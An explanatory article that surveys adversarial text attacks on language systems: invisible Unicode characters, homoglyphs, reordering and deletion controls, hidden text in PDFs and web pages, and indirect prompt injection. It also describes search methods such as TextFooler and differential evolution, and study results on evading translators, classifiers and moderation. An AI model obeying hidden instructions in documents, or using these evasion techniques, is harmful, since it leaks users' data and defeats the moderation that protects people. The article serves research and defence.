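# Adversarial text attacks on language-processing systems: data security, public trust and the harm done by changes readers cannot see

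## What an adversarial text attack is

An adversarial text attack is a deliberate change to a text that makes a language-processing system make a mistake or act as the attacker wants. Changing one letter can be enough. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look alike on a screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, describes entering the word "paypal" in Google Translate, from English to Russian. The service correctly returned "PayPal" when the word was in Latin letters, but returned the Russian word for "father" when the Cyrillic letter replaced the Latin one.

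Language-processing software also filters email, moderates posts on social networks, ranks search results and answers questions about documents, so a misread text can do more harm than a bad translation. Researchers call the attacker's change to a text a perturbation. A small perturbation has an effect because people and software read the same stored text in different ways.

### Code points, rendering and tokens

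A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. The Unicode standard, which nearly all current software follows, assigns each character a number called a code point. The Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072, which programmers write as U+0061 and U+0430. Version 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, contains 172,808 characters, from living and dead scripts to emoji. An encoding turns code points into bytes. The most common encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per code point, with one for the Latin letter and two for the Cyrillic.

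A standard that covers every script necessarily contains many look-alike characters. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo reports that Unicode's table of confusable shapes contains 6,565 characters. Software cannot simply reject text that mixes scripts. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*, Latin letters are quite common inside text of other scripts because English is so widely used in commerce.

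Text reaches a human reader through rendering, which turns stored characters into what appears on the screen. A program interprets the bytes as code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters (such as those that set the direction of writing) and draws the font's shape for each remaining character. Some valid characters, called invisible characters, have no shape, so they remain in the stored text but don't appear on the screen.

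A language model receives text through a tokenizer, a program that cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each one has an index number in a fixed vocabulary. Early systems kept a dictionary of whole words and replaced any word that had not occurred in training with a single "unknown" placeholder. Most later systems split rare words into common fragments, which lets a model handle words that were not in its training data. A foreign character in the middle of a word disrupts both methods. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, reports that altered words turn into the unknown placeholder or into the wrong fragments, and that the attack often altered the names and main verbs on which a claim depended. Many current large language models use tokenizers that can fall back on single bytes, so no character is unknown to them, but the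 altered word still becomes an unusual string of tokens.

This second route doesn't use the shapes of letters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) points out that the language models of its time had no built-in notion of visual similarity, so they treated a look-alike as just another character. When the researchers replaced characters with similar-looking ones, the models' performance dropped substantially across several tasks, while human readers had little or no trouble. Models have changed a great deal since 2019, but they still take in text as tokens rather than as the shapes people see.

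In a modern neural network, each token's index number points to a list of numbers learned in training, which the network combines with the lists for the surrounding tokens. A classifier then computes a score for each possible label, such as "spam" or "toxic", and applies a threshold to reach a decision. SpamBayes, an older spam filter, used no neural network. It scored each token by how often it had occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, then compared the score of the whole message with two thresholds to label it spam, legitimate or unsure (*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2020). In both kinds of model, an attacker can change the score by changing the tokens.

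A large language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Changing one token can therefore alter everything that follows. The user's request and the document it concerns reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so words in the document can act as instructions.

### Adversarial examples

The name for an input altered in this way comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a classifier f had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change r to the pixels of each image x that would produce a chosen label l, so that f(x + r) = l. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Changes that people could hardly see led a well-known network to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

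*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave what became a standard definition of adversarial examples: inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Ordinary typing errors fall outside this definition, however much trouble they cause, because they aren't intentional. A comparison by Szegedy's group shows how differently a model can respond to deliberate changes and random damage. The group covered handwritten digits with so much random noise that people could barely read them, and a classifier still recognized about half. It recognized none of the digits that the researchers had altered on purpose, although those remained easy to read.

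Adversarial attacks appeared in text first, before they had that name. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004 and call the belief that it began with images a misconception. Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get an email past a filter without making it much harder to read. Meanwhile, spammers were doing much the same by hand, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail.

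But text is harder than an image to alter unnoticed. A pixel's brightness can change by an amount too small to see; in the ostrich pictures, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text is discrete, so a letter cannot be changed by a similarly small amount. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (natural language processing), report that people notice a changed letter or word more readily than a changed image, and that a spell-checker catches many character-level attacks. Synonyms and paraphrases avoid spelling errors but may change the meaning or read oddly.

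Changes to a text's encoding largely avoid this difficulty because they alter the code points but not the rendered shapes. Boucher calls a perturbation imperceptible if a standard program renders the text exactly as before, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader to notice in common fonts. Such perturbations use invisible characters, look-alike characters (homoglyphs), or control characters that reorder or delete the surrounding text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that messages containing invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android and iOS.

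### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide data protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and text attacks threaten all three. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can obtain it. Integrity means that data and results are free of tampering. Availability means that legitimate users can rely on a service when they need it.

Most of the research concerns integrity. The attacker applies a perturbation p to a text x so that the model's output f(p(x)) differs from f(x), while the text looks the same to a reader. In one of Boucher's examples, a detector gave a short insult a 96.8% chance of being toxic, and an 8.2% chance after he added invisible characters. That detector predates the current generation of models, but the example illustrates the failure. The insult still reaches its victim, and the platform's record of it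 is wrong.

Availability attacks make a system slow or useless. Boucher found perturbations that at least doubled the time models needed to process a text. In an older attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, Huang and colleagues (2011) designed emails that raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary once the filter had trained on them, so its owner could no longer count on receiving legitimate mail. Security researchers call tampering with training data poisoning, whereas in evasion the attacker leaves the model alone and alters only what it processes afterwards. Poisoning can also serve integrity attacks. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used look-alike letters as a concealed trigger, which a model responds to because someone has tampered with its training.

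A text attack breaches confidentiality when it makes a system release information it should keep private. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, an attacker may place instructions in an email that make an AI assistant pass on its user's private data. Such an attack also breaches integrity, because the assistant leaks the data by doing something its user never asked for. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classes breaches of confidentiality as "privacy" attacks on machine learning, and includes the extraction of a model's training data and internal parameters. It also notes that companies now connect language models to their databases and documents, which puts more data within an attacker's reach.

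### What the attacker wants and what he knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong output t, so that f(p(x)) = t. The two are the same for a spam filter with two labels, because the only wrong label for a spam message is "legitimate". The difference is large in translation, where an untargeted attack that garbles a sentence is mostly a nuisance. Boucher also gives a targeted example, in which a sentence on screen asks the reader to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gives the account number as 4321.

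Attackers also differ in their access to the system. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change will raise its error fastest. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial service, and NIST says the main reason to study these attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, they see only the system's outputs, which may be a label alone or a label with a confidence score, and they find a perturbation by trying variants. NIST considers this the most practical kind of attack and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters.

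Even in a "black box" attack, the attacker knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli observe that an attacker always knows what the system is for and must have some idea which features of the input matter to it. A spammer, for example, knows that the filter processes words. He may also be able to build his own model, attack that, and send the result to the real one. Szegedy's group found that a fairly large share of their altered images also misled networks trained on entirely different data. Keeping a model secret therefore gives only partial protection.

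### Misread text and hidden text

Attackers who alter text have two aims, which are easy to confuse because the same characters can serve both. One is to make software misread text that people can still read. A phishing email, a threat or a false rumour works only if people understand it, so the sender keeps it legible and disrupts only the tokens the software processes.

The other is to make software read what a person cannot see. The attacker hides text in a document, page or email, and the person who gives it to an AI system does not know the text is there. The words can be coloured to match the background, or spelled out in invisible Unicode characters, a technique called ASCII smuggling. A single invisible character can break up a word for a classifier, and a long run of them can carry whole sentences to a language model. In Version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium tightened its wording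 on variation selectors, invisible characters meant to choose between forms of a visible one, and recommended that software display those that appear where they should not. It cited research showing that sequences of these characters could be used to attack AI applications.

When a moderation system misreads an insult, it fails the people it should protect, but anyone who sees the post can still recognize the insult and report it. Readers cannot report hidden text because they do not see it.

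### Who attacks

Criminals seeking money have the longest record of using these attacks. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018 the security company Avanan discovered phishers putting invisible zero-width characters into malicious web addresses to get past the defences of Microsoft's Office 365.

On social networks the motives are more often political. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists people who spread hate speech and rumours, as well as state agencies that use automated accounts and trolls against foreign rivals and their own citizens. Boucher imagines a government that wants to incite violence against a minority, in a language that a platform's moderators do not speak. The moderators would depend on machine translation and automatic detection, so perturbations that defeated both would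 leave them with very few ways to detect the incitement. He presents this scenario as plausible but cites no actual case.

Other people use the same techniques to disguise where a text came from. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) tests whether typing errors, homoglyphs and invisible formatting characters can get machine-written text past detectors, which would help people pass it off as their own. Dissidents and fraudsters may both want to hide their identity from stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, and *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) studies homoglyphs as a way to do so.

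Real attackers also tend to use simpler methods than those in the research literature. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without using the optimization methods common in academic papers. The detector analysed images of web pages, so the finding applies to text only by analogy, but the phishers of 2018 likewise needed only characters that anyone can copy and paste.

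## How text can look the same and read differently

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes four classes of changes that alter a model's input without changing how the text looks on screen: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. Each uses a feature of Unicode that works as intended. A chapter of Boucher's thesis, developed from the paper, illustrates each class with a sentence that a model translated from English into French. The translation models are now several years old, so the examples show how the changes work but not how often they would succeed today.

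### What a model makes of a broken word

Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. A common word such as "technology" becomes one token, or a few at most, because its letters occur together so often. An invisible character between the "e" and the "c" prevents the tokenizer from assembling the whole word, so it produces something like "te", the invisible character and "chnology".

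Boucher added a few invisible characters to the sentence "The technology is there to do it", and a model translated it into French as "La chnologie de l'environnement est la chnologie de l'environnement à l'environnement". The model gave a fragment of "technology" a French ending and repeated a phrase about the environment that has no basis in the English.

The fragment "chnology" causes trouble because a model learns each token's list of numbers from the contexts in which the token occurred. Tokens with related meanings get similar lists. *Fall of Giants*, a 2021 study of invisible characters, gives the example of "dog", whose list is closer to that of "cat" than to that of "hello". The list for "technology" reflects many sentences about technology, but "chnology" has rarely or never occurred by itself, so its list contains little useful information.

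Older systems lose even more information when they replace an unfamiliar word with an "unknown" placeholder. Every placeholder has the same list of numbers, so the model processes a surname, an insult and a typing error identically. "Liam meets Noel" may become "unknown meets unknown". Designers of translation systems dealt with this by numbering the placeholders and copying the original names back into the translation. Boucher observes that passing unknown words through to the output generally helps readers, but also gives attackers a surprisingly large opportunity.

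A classifier can mislabel a text if the damaged word is the one that would have decided the label. If "hate" drops out of "I hate this album", a sentiment classifier has only "I", "this" and "album" to work with. The damage can also affect how intact words are processed. Most modern language models use attention, a mechanism that adjusts the numbers for each token according to the tokens around it. Boucher expects such models to treat a word differently when unknown tokens surround it, although he offers this as a likely cause and did not measure it separately.

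### Invisible characters

Boucher's experiments used the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner. These characters have ordinary uses. Persian writers need the non-joiner to keep certain letters apart, and the joiner combines several emoji into one. Boucher prints a string that looks like "123" but contains 100 characters, because 97 non-joiners follow the digits. The title of his chapter, "Bad Characters", contains another thousand invisible characters.

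An invisible character adds an unknown token to the text, and if it falls inside a word, it also splits the word into pieces. *Fall of Giants* reports that Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you" when the input had invisible characters among its letters. The only visible sign of the change to the input was the counter under the box, which showed 31 characters for a sentence of 16.

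The attack fails if the software discards the added character but keeps the rest of the word. *Fall of Giants* compared models that work with single characters and models that work with whole words. A character-based model that drops anything unknown recovers the original word. A word-based model that follows the same rule drops the entire word, because the altered spelling isn't in its vocabulary, so one invisible character in every word could leave it with an empty sentence. In tests on negative tweets, under 4% passed as positive with the character-based model, against nearly 38% with the word-based one.

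Boucher also found models that invisible characters did not affect, including one that finds names in text, one that detects emotions and IBM's toxic-content classifier. He suggests that their training data contained such characters or, more likely for the IBM model, that the tokenizer ignored the ones he used. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions still worked against the IBM classifier.

Fonts and viewing programs also limit which characters stay hidden. Under the Unicode standard, these characters should have no visible shape, but a font designer may give them one. Many fonts also lack rare characters, and most software then displays an empty box, which reveals the change. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 130 invisible characters as hidden marks for tracing the texts used to train a model. Only 20 stayed invisible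 and recoverable in a PDF set in DejaVu Sans, and only 2 did in Helvetica.

Copying and pasting from the PDF could remove more of them, depending on the viewer. Evince and Gmail's built-in viewer preserved all 20, Chrome preserved 19, Acrobat Reader 6 and Firefox none. Two people who copy the same sentence from the same file into an AI system may therefore submit different text.

### Homoglyphs

A homoglyph attack replaces a character with a look-alike, so the text keeps its length. Within the English alphabet, a lowercase "l" resembles a capital "I" in many fonts, and "rn" can pass for "m". Unicode provides many more look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters meant to share a shape and another of characters people are likely to confuse. Boucher found he could produce similar lists automatically by using an image-recognition network to group pictures of characters.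 An attacker could therefore search for look-alikes in whatever font a victim uses.

In the "paypal" example, the one Cyrillic "а" kept the stored word from matching the company's name, and Google Translate returned "папа", Russian for "father". Boucher doesn't trace how Google's system produced this, and outsiders cannot inspect it. A plausible explanation is that the system had to build a translation from the remaining pieces, and "папа", pronounced "papa", was the nearest common Russian word. The output contains no garbled letters or error message, so a reader who sees only the Russian has no reason to suspect a mistake.

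If the tokenizer's vocabulary includes the altered form of a word, the model uses the numbers it learned for that rare token from few examples. If not, the tokenizer splits the word into pieces or marks it as unknown. Boucher replaced one letter in each of three words in "I just can't believe where she was". The French translation meant "I believe that I cannot underestimate the place where the scribe e was". The stray "e" appears to be left over from "she".

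Homoglyphs survive copying because the letter on the screen is itself the altered character, but retyping the word removes them. They also depend on the font more than invisible characters do, since two letters that look the same in one font may differ slightly in another. In his search-engine tests, Boucher first chose look-alikes at random, then added a version with hand-picked letters to make the changes less visible.

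### Reorderings

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, while English runs from left to right. A line of Arabic that quotes an English phrase needs both directions, so Unicode defines a Bidirectional Algorithm that sets the display order of the characters. Unicode also provides invisible control characters that let a writer override this order. An attacker can use these to store characters in one order and display them in another.

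In Boucher's account number example, the stored text contains the digits 4321, preceded by a control character that makes the text after it display from right to left. A person therefore sees 1234. Translation software does not apply the control character. Its tokenizer often replaces the character with a generic unknown token, which has little influence on the translation, and passes on the digits in their stored order. The French output contains no control character, so its reader sees 4321.

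In this case the model translated the digits exactly as they were stored, so it made no mistake in the ordinary sense. The attack works well on numbers because reordered digits still form a valid number, while reordered letters usually don't form a word. When Boucher stored the "la" of "black" in reverse, for example, the French translation of "A black box in your car?" was a string of repeated letters. He warns of the danger to payment instructions that are translated before someone acts on them. The person who approved the English version and the person who pays from the French one would see different account numbers, though each number would be clear.

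Reordering depends on how a program implements the Bidirectional Algorithm, not on the font. Implementations handle some control sequences differently, so an attack that works in one application may be visible in another. Each reordering in Boucher's experiments required ten characters, compared with one for an invisible character or a homoglyph.

### Deletions

Unicode inherited a few control characters from teletype machines and punched tape. Backspace and delete remove a neighbouring character, and a carriage return moves back to the start of the line so that new text overwrites the old. An attacker can insert an extra letter followed by a backspace. A program that applies the backspace displays neither, but both remain in the stored text, so a tokenizer processes the extra letter along with the rest of the word.

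Boucher added letters to the sentence "This really is a must for our nation", breaking up "really" and "nation". The French translation had the invented word "réalyya" as its subject and ended with "la naissance de l'amour" (the birth of love). "Naissance" seems to come from what remained of "nation".

Deletions are the hardest of the four to use in practice. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually can't rely on a victim to paste it and has to send the stored characters directly to the model. In Boucher's later tests, deletions also left visible traces in most web browsers, and he expected attackers to avoid using them there. These results weaken his claim that deletion attacks are generally independent of the platform.

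### Early uses

Fraudsters used look-alike characters long before researchers tested them on language models. The earliest case Boucher found dates from July 2000, when someone registered PayPal's web address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l" to trick people into revealing their passwords. Some browsers responded by displaying addresses in lowercase. For addresses with foreign letters, the internet's standards body introduced Punycode, which rewrites them in plain Latin characters. A browser can then display a suspicious name as an obvious jumble that begins with "xn--". This created a small problem, because a Punycode address can contain a familiar name. For example, "xn--google" stands for four Chinese characters that make no sense together. Punycode also doesn't protect against look-alikes outside web addresses.

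Scammers used direction controls to disguise the endings of file names, so a malicious program looked like a harmless document. In 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed how to handle invisible zero-width characters they had found in sextortion emails, which threaten to publish intimate material unless the victim pays. Boucher says filter designers knew of such tricks but did not consider them a main concern. *Fall of Giants* describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) called ELISA, whose controller sent it commands in zero-width characters inside public posts on social networks.

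Researchers first studied changes that readers could see. For *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, a team in Darmstadt wrote a program in 2019 that replaced letters at random with similar-looking ones, many of them the same letter with an accent. Six people tried to restore the original sentences. They recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, even when each character had an 80% chance of being altered. They did about as well on text with simple accents as on unaltered text.

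The team also examined the numbers that a language model had learned for individual characters. Apart from a few standard cases, the characters whose numbers were closest to those of a given letter did not look like it, and many were unrelated Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Training on a billion words of text had given the model almost no information about what letters look like.

Readers could still see the accents. In 2021, the zero-width attack in *Fall of Giants* used invisible characters instead, and it affected 11 of the 12 commercial services tested, which came from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Bad Characters* added the other three classes the same year. Pajola and Conti, who wrote *Fall of Giants*, later extended the idea from single characters to whole files. Their 2025 paper with Castagnaro, Salviati and others, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, studied attacks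 on data loaders, the components that read documents into an AI system.

### Hidden text in documents and web pages

A document contains text and instructions for displaying it, and an attacker can use those instructions to hide ordinary words. The simplest way is to print the words in the background colour. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a collection of test files with text hidden in this and other ways. Some of the text was too small or too faint to read, some lay beyond the edge of the page, and some was hidden by a PDF setting that leaves letters undrawn. That setting is part of the format, so a file that uses it is valid.

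Web pages can also hide text. The words of a page are in its HTML code, while separate style rules control their colour, size and position. A rule can hide a paragraph or place it outside the visible area. HTML also allows comments, which are notes for programmers that browsers never display. Visitors to the page do not see any of this text, but software can read it in the page's source.

Fonts can make a program read different text from what a person sees, even when no text is hidden. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain how this works in PDF files, which store each character as a code. The font contains the shape to draw for that code, and a separate table maps the code to a Unicode character. The format doesn't require the two to match. A code can appear on the page as an "R" while the table maps it to an "A", which is the letter a program reads.

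PDF files can also include replacement text for a passage, a feature that helps screen readers for blind people and makes copying easier. In Liu and Ming's illustration, the page displays the word "SAFE" and the replacement text is "FRAUD". Some programs that extract text will return "FRAUD".

The order of the text can differ too. A PDF file places each piece of text by its coordinates, so the pieces can be stored in any sequence. Suppose a person reads a two-column table row by row as A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column first, a simple extractor returns A, C, E, B, D, F. Every entry is visible and correct, but a figure may end up next to the wrong label. This can also happen by accident, because the stored order often reflects how a program generated the file.

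Documents with hidden prompts already circulate. *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of how to detect these prompts, began with 18 scientific preprints that contained them. The researchers then found more PDF and HTML files, including CVs, by searching Google for phrases such as "recommend hiring this candidate".

### Why text extractors pass hidden text on

Most AI systems that accept documents first run an extractor, a program that pulls out the text and passes it to the model. Users normally don't see its output. The extractor can recover the characters in a file without drawing the page. For each code in a PDF, it looks up the corresponding Unicode character in the font's table. If the table is missing, it tries the names of the letter shapes, and if those are missing too, it may use the code itself. None of these steps requires it to check whether a person could see the result, so it can extract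 white text on a white page, which has the same character codes as black text.

Liu and Ming note that a PDF's text is stored separately from its visible page so that people can search it, copy from it and listen to it through a screen reader, and that the format predates the practice of feeding documents to language models. They identified 25 ways a PDF's visible page and its extracted text can differ, then tested them on 16 PDF programs. Each of the 25 produced a mismatch in at least one program. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two widely used extractors, returned every piece of hidden text in the test set. More elaborate programs filtered out some kinds of hidden text but returned others. Even Adobe Acrobat, the most resistant of the ten programs that could both display pages and extract text, produced a mismatch in 9 of the 25 cases.

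The differences also affected AI models' answers. In March 2026 Liu and Ming sent test documents to seven commercial AI services and asked for summaries or answers to simple questions. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 techniques worked at least once in ten attempts, and most of those worked at least eight times. When the researchers removed the manipulation but kept the visible text and the question, none of 1,260 attempts produced the false content. The hidden material made harmless false claims, so the experiment shows that altered text can affect an answer, but it does not test whether a model would obey a hidden command.

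Extraction also destroys evidence. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that innocent-looking words may be suspicious because of their colour, size or position. Converting the file to plain text discards that information, so a filter that runs afterwards can check only the wording. Web content poses the same problem. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) describes a test system that splits web pages into passages for a language model and makes the removal of hidden or off-screen text optional. Unless someone switches that step on, hidden and visible words enter the same passages.

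Software can instead turn each page into an image and read the words from the image, so that it works from what a person would see. This requires more computation, and a service may not do it consistently. Liu and Ming found that, in one commercial chat service, the hidden content was absent from the model's input for short PDF files but present for longer ones, possibly because the service had switched to ordinary text extraction.

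## How attackers find a change that works

An attacker who can't see inside a system has to learn by trial which changes mislead it. Researchers treat this as a search problem. They define what counts as success, limit how far the text may change, and have a program try variants and keep the best ones.

### The problem in formal terms

An attacker looks for a change p to a text x that makes a system f give a different output, f(p(x)) ≠ f(x), or a chosen output t, f(p(x)) = t. Boucher and colleagues add the condition dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b, where dist measures how far the altered text is from the original and b is the perturbation budget. The definition allows any measure of distance, and a common one is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. It is 1 for "cat" and "cart". For attacks that replace whole words,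 researchers usually count the replaced words.

An availability attack aims to slow the system down. The attacker looks for a change p that makes time(f(p(x))) exceed time(f(x)) by as much as possible, where time is how long the system takes to produce its output. Researchers call such inputs sponge examples. The output may still be correct, because the damage is the delay and the extra computation.

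The budget matters because readers can normally see changes, so an attacker who replaces words must make only a few replacements. Invisible characters remove this constraint, since a sentence looks the same with one of them as with a hundred. Boucher therefore calls the budget effectively "free". In practice, services still limit the length of their input, although the limit can be generous. Microsoft's translation service accepted 10,000 characters when Boucher's team tested it, and the team's test inputs had fewer than 50. A program can also easily count a large number of invisible characters if it is written to check for them.

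For changes of this kind, the budget in an experiment is more a measure of the model than of the attacker. A model that fails after one change is more fragile than one that fails after five.

Even if an attacker can make only a few changes, there are far too many variants to test them all. For example, there are about two billion ways to add five invisible characters, chosen from three kinds, to a sentence of 60 characters. The attacker needs a method that finds a good variant after a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

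### Replacing the words that matter most

The best-known word-level attacks begin by working out which words the model depends on. For example, an attacker might want to change how a classifier labels the negative film review "a tedious film with one good scene". The attacker's program removes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in "negative" falls. If removing "tedious" lowers it most, the program tries replacements such as "slow" or "lengthy" and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. It then moves on to the next most important word, continuing until the label changes or it reaches a preset limit. Computer scientists call this a greedy search because it takes the best option at each step and doesn't reconsider earlier choices.

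According to *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020, ranks the important words and replaces them with others of similar meaning and grammatical role. It chooses the replacements from words whose embeddings, or learned lists of numbers, are closest to that of the original word.

BERT-Attack, from the same year, gets its replacements from a language model. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how the program hides one word of the text and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to compute the probability of each possible word from the rest of the text. The program then replaces words in order of importance until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of replacements. A related method, CLARE, can also insert words and merge neighbouring ones. Words chosen by a language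 model suit the sentence, but they don't necessarily keep its meaning. For example, "bad" fits the gap in "one ___ scene" as well as "good" does.

These methods work best when the system returns a confidence score. If it returns only a label, removing a single word usually changes nothing the attacker can observe. Some attacks therefore begin by replacing many words at once to change the label, then bring the text as close to the original as they can while keeping the wrong label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes two of these, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer. In another method, the attacker asks the large language model under attack to swap words for synonyms, submits the result to the same model, and repeats the process up to twenty times. In the paper's own method, the attacker prompts the model for its confidence and uses the answer to guide the search.

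Every attempt requires a query to the system, and the number needed is hard to predict. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a detector for malicious web requests, compared several of these attacks on two collections of requests. TextFooler needed more queries than two rival methods on one collection and fewer on the other.

### Differential evolution

Boucher and his colleagues needed a black-box search that worked for all four of their classes of encoding change. They chose differential evolution, which starts with random guesses and improves them by combining them.

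Each guess, or candidate, is a list of numbers that encodes where in the text to make the changes and which characters to use. The program creates 32 candidates at random, applies each one to the text, runs the system and scores the result. For each candidate in turn, it then picks three candidates a, b and c at random and computes a + F × (b − c), where F is a fixed weight between 0 and 2. It copies some of the resulting numbers into a copy of the current candidate and runs the system again. If the new version scores at least as well as the old one, it replaces the old one.

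The difference b − c sets the size of the steps. At first the candidates are scattered, so the differences are large and the search covers a wide area. As good candidates accumulate in the same region, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

The score depends on the attacker's goal. To spoil a translation, the program maximizes the Levenshtein distance between the new translation and the original one. To obtain a chosen output, it minimizes the distance to that output. For a sponge example, it maximizes the running time. The team found that the results settled quickly, so it stopped the search after at most ten rounds. With 32 candidates, that comes to about 350 queries per text, within the range NIST gives for current black-box attacks.

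The method isn't guaranteed to find the best possible change, so Boucher and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. A longer search would probably have found more damaging changes. An attacker may not need the method, however. When Boucher made examples by hand, the first or second random change often worked, particularly against classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs.

TextAttack, an open-source library that researchers use to test models, includes the method and many of the word-level attacks, so an attacker doesn't have to write the code.

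### Results on the models of 2021

The team tested eight models, five open-source and three commercial, from Facebook, Google, Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft. They allowed between zero and five changes per text. Each change could belong to any of the four classes, so five changes could involve anywhere from five characters in the stored text (for invisible characters or homoglyphs) to fifty (for reorderings).

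To test translation, they altered 500 English sentences from a standard test set and had a Facebook model translate them into French. They compared the output with reference translations using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences the two have in common. Scores fell further with each additional change. Reorderings moved the output furthest from the original translation. The search took about seven minutes per sentence on average, which is slow for altering a stream of messages but fast enough for tampering with a single payment instruction.

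Commercial services charge for each request, so the team tested Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service on only 20 sentences and limited the search to three rounds. The translations still got worse, and sentences prepared for one service also worked fairly well against the other. The test shows that this can happen, but 20 sentences are too few to estimate how often.

A textual entailment model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The team attacked a version of RoBERTa, a model descended from BERT, and a single change significantly lowered its accuracy on 500 test items. They then tried to force each of the three labels in turn on 100 items. With five changes, up to 80.0% of these attempts succeeded, though about a third would have succeeded with no change because one of the three labels is already correct.

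The search in that experiment used the probability the model assigned to each label. When the team repeated it using only the label the model chose, the attack succeeded 79.6% of the time. A company would therefore have gained almost no protection from this attack by hiding its model's confidence scores.

Another experiment attacked a model that finds names in a text and labels them by type, such as person or place. With 500 texts and four possible target labels, up to 90.2% of the attacks succeeded. Because altered words split into unpredictable numbers of tokens, the team counted an attack as successful if any part of the output carried the target label. This generous criterion means the figure can't be compared directly with the 80.0% for entailment. Against a model that assigns one of six emotions to a text, up to 79.2% of attacks succeeded, again on 500 texts.

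Invisible characters had no effect on these two models or on IBM's toxicity classifier, so neither of the last two figures came from them. The paper's statement that every model was vulnerable is therefore true only of the four classes of changes taken together.

The team also searched for sponge examples, which are inputs that slow a model down, using the same translation model and another 500 sentences. Invisible characters do this by giving the model more tokens to process. Homoglyphs can do it without adding a character, because some take longer to process than the letters they replace. Reorderings caused the longest delays. An earlier attack by Shumailov and others, which inserted Chinese characters into Russian text, had slowed models down more, but readers could see the inserted characters. The team suggests, but did not test, that many such requests sent in parallel could overload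 a translation service.

The researchers compared their invisible changes with visible ones by running five older attacks on the entailment model, including TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them. Ten invisible changes succeeded about as often as the visible methods. The advantage of invisible changes was that an attacker could add more of them without anyone noticing.

Robustness scores depend on the attacker as well as the model. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* defines robustness as R = 1 − k/N, where k is the number of successful attacks and N is the number of attempts. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, R is 0.7. The same model would get a lower score against a more patient attacker or one with a larger budget, so a high R from a brief search is weak evidence of safety.

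### Whether readers notice replaced words

Researchers who developed word-level attacks usually used a computer program to check whether the altered text kept its meaning. Those who asked people rarely asked more than ten. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked 378 adults, whom they recruited through university networks, LinkedIn and a paid survey platform.

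Researchers used nine word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CLARE, against models that label film and service reviews as positive or negative. The attacks produced 25,283 texts that misled the models, and about 3,000 of these went into a survey. In the first part of the survey, each participant saw five altered texts mixed with five genuine ones. Participants judged whether each text was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

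An attack on a filter achieves little if readers no longer understand the intended message. Participants gave the intended label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals. For CLARE and BAE, which use a language model to fill gaps, the figure was 55.4%, not much better than guessing. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which did not differ significantly from the originals. This is probably because TextFooler looks for words close in meaning, while the other two look for words that fit the surrounding text.

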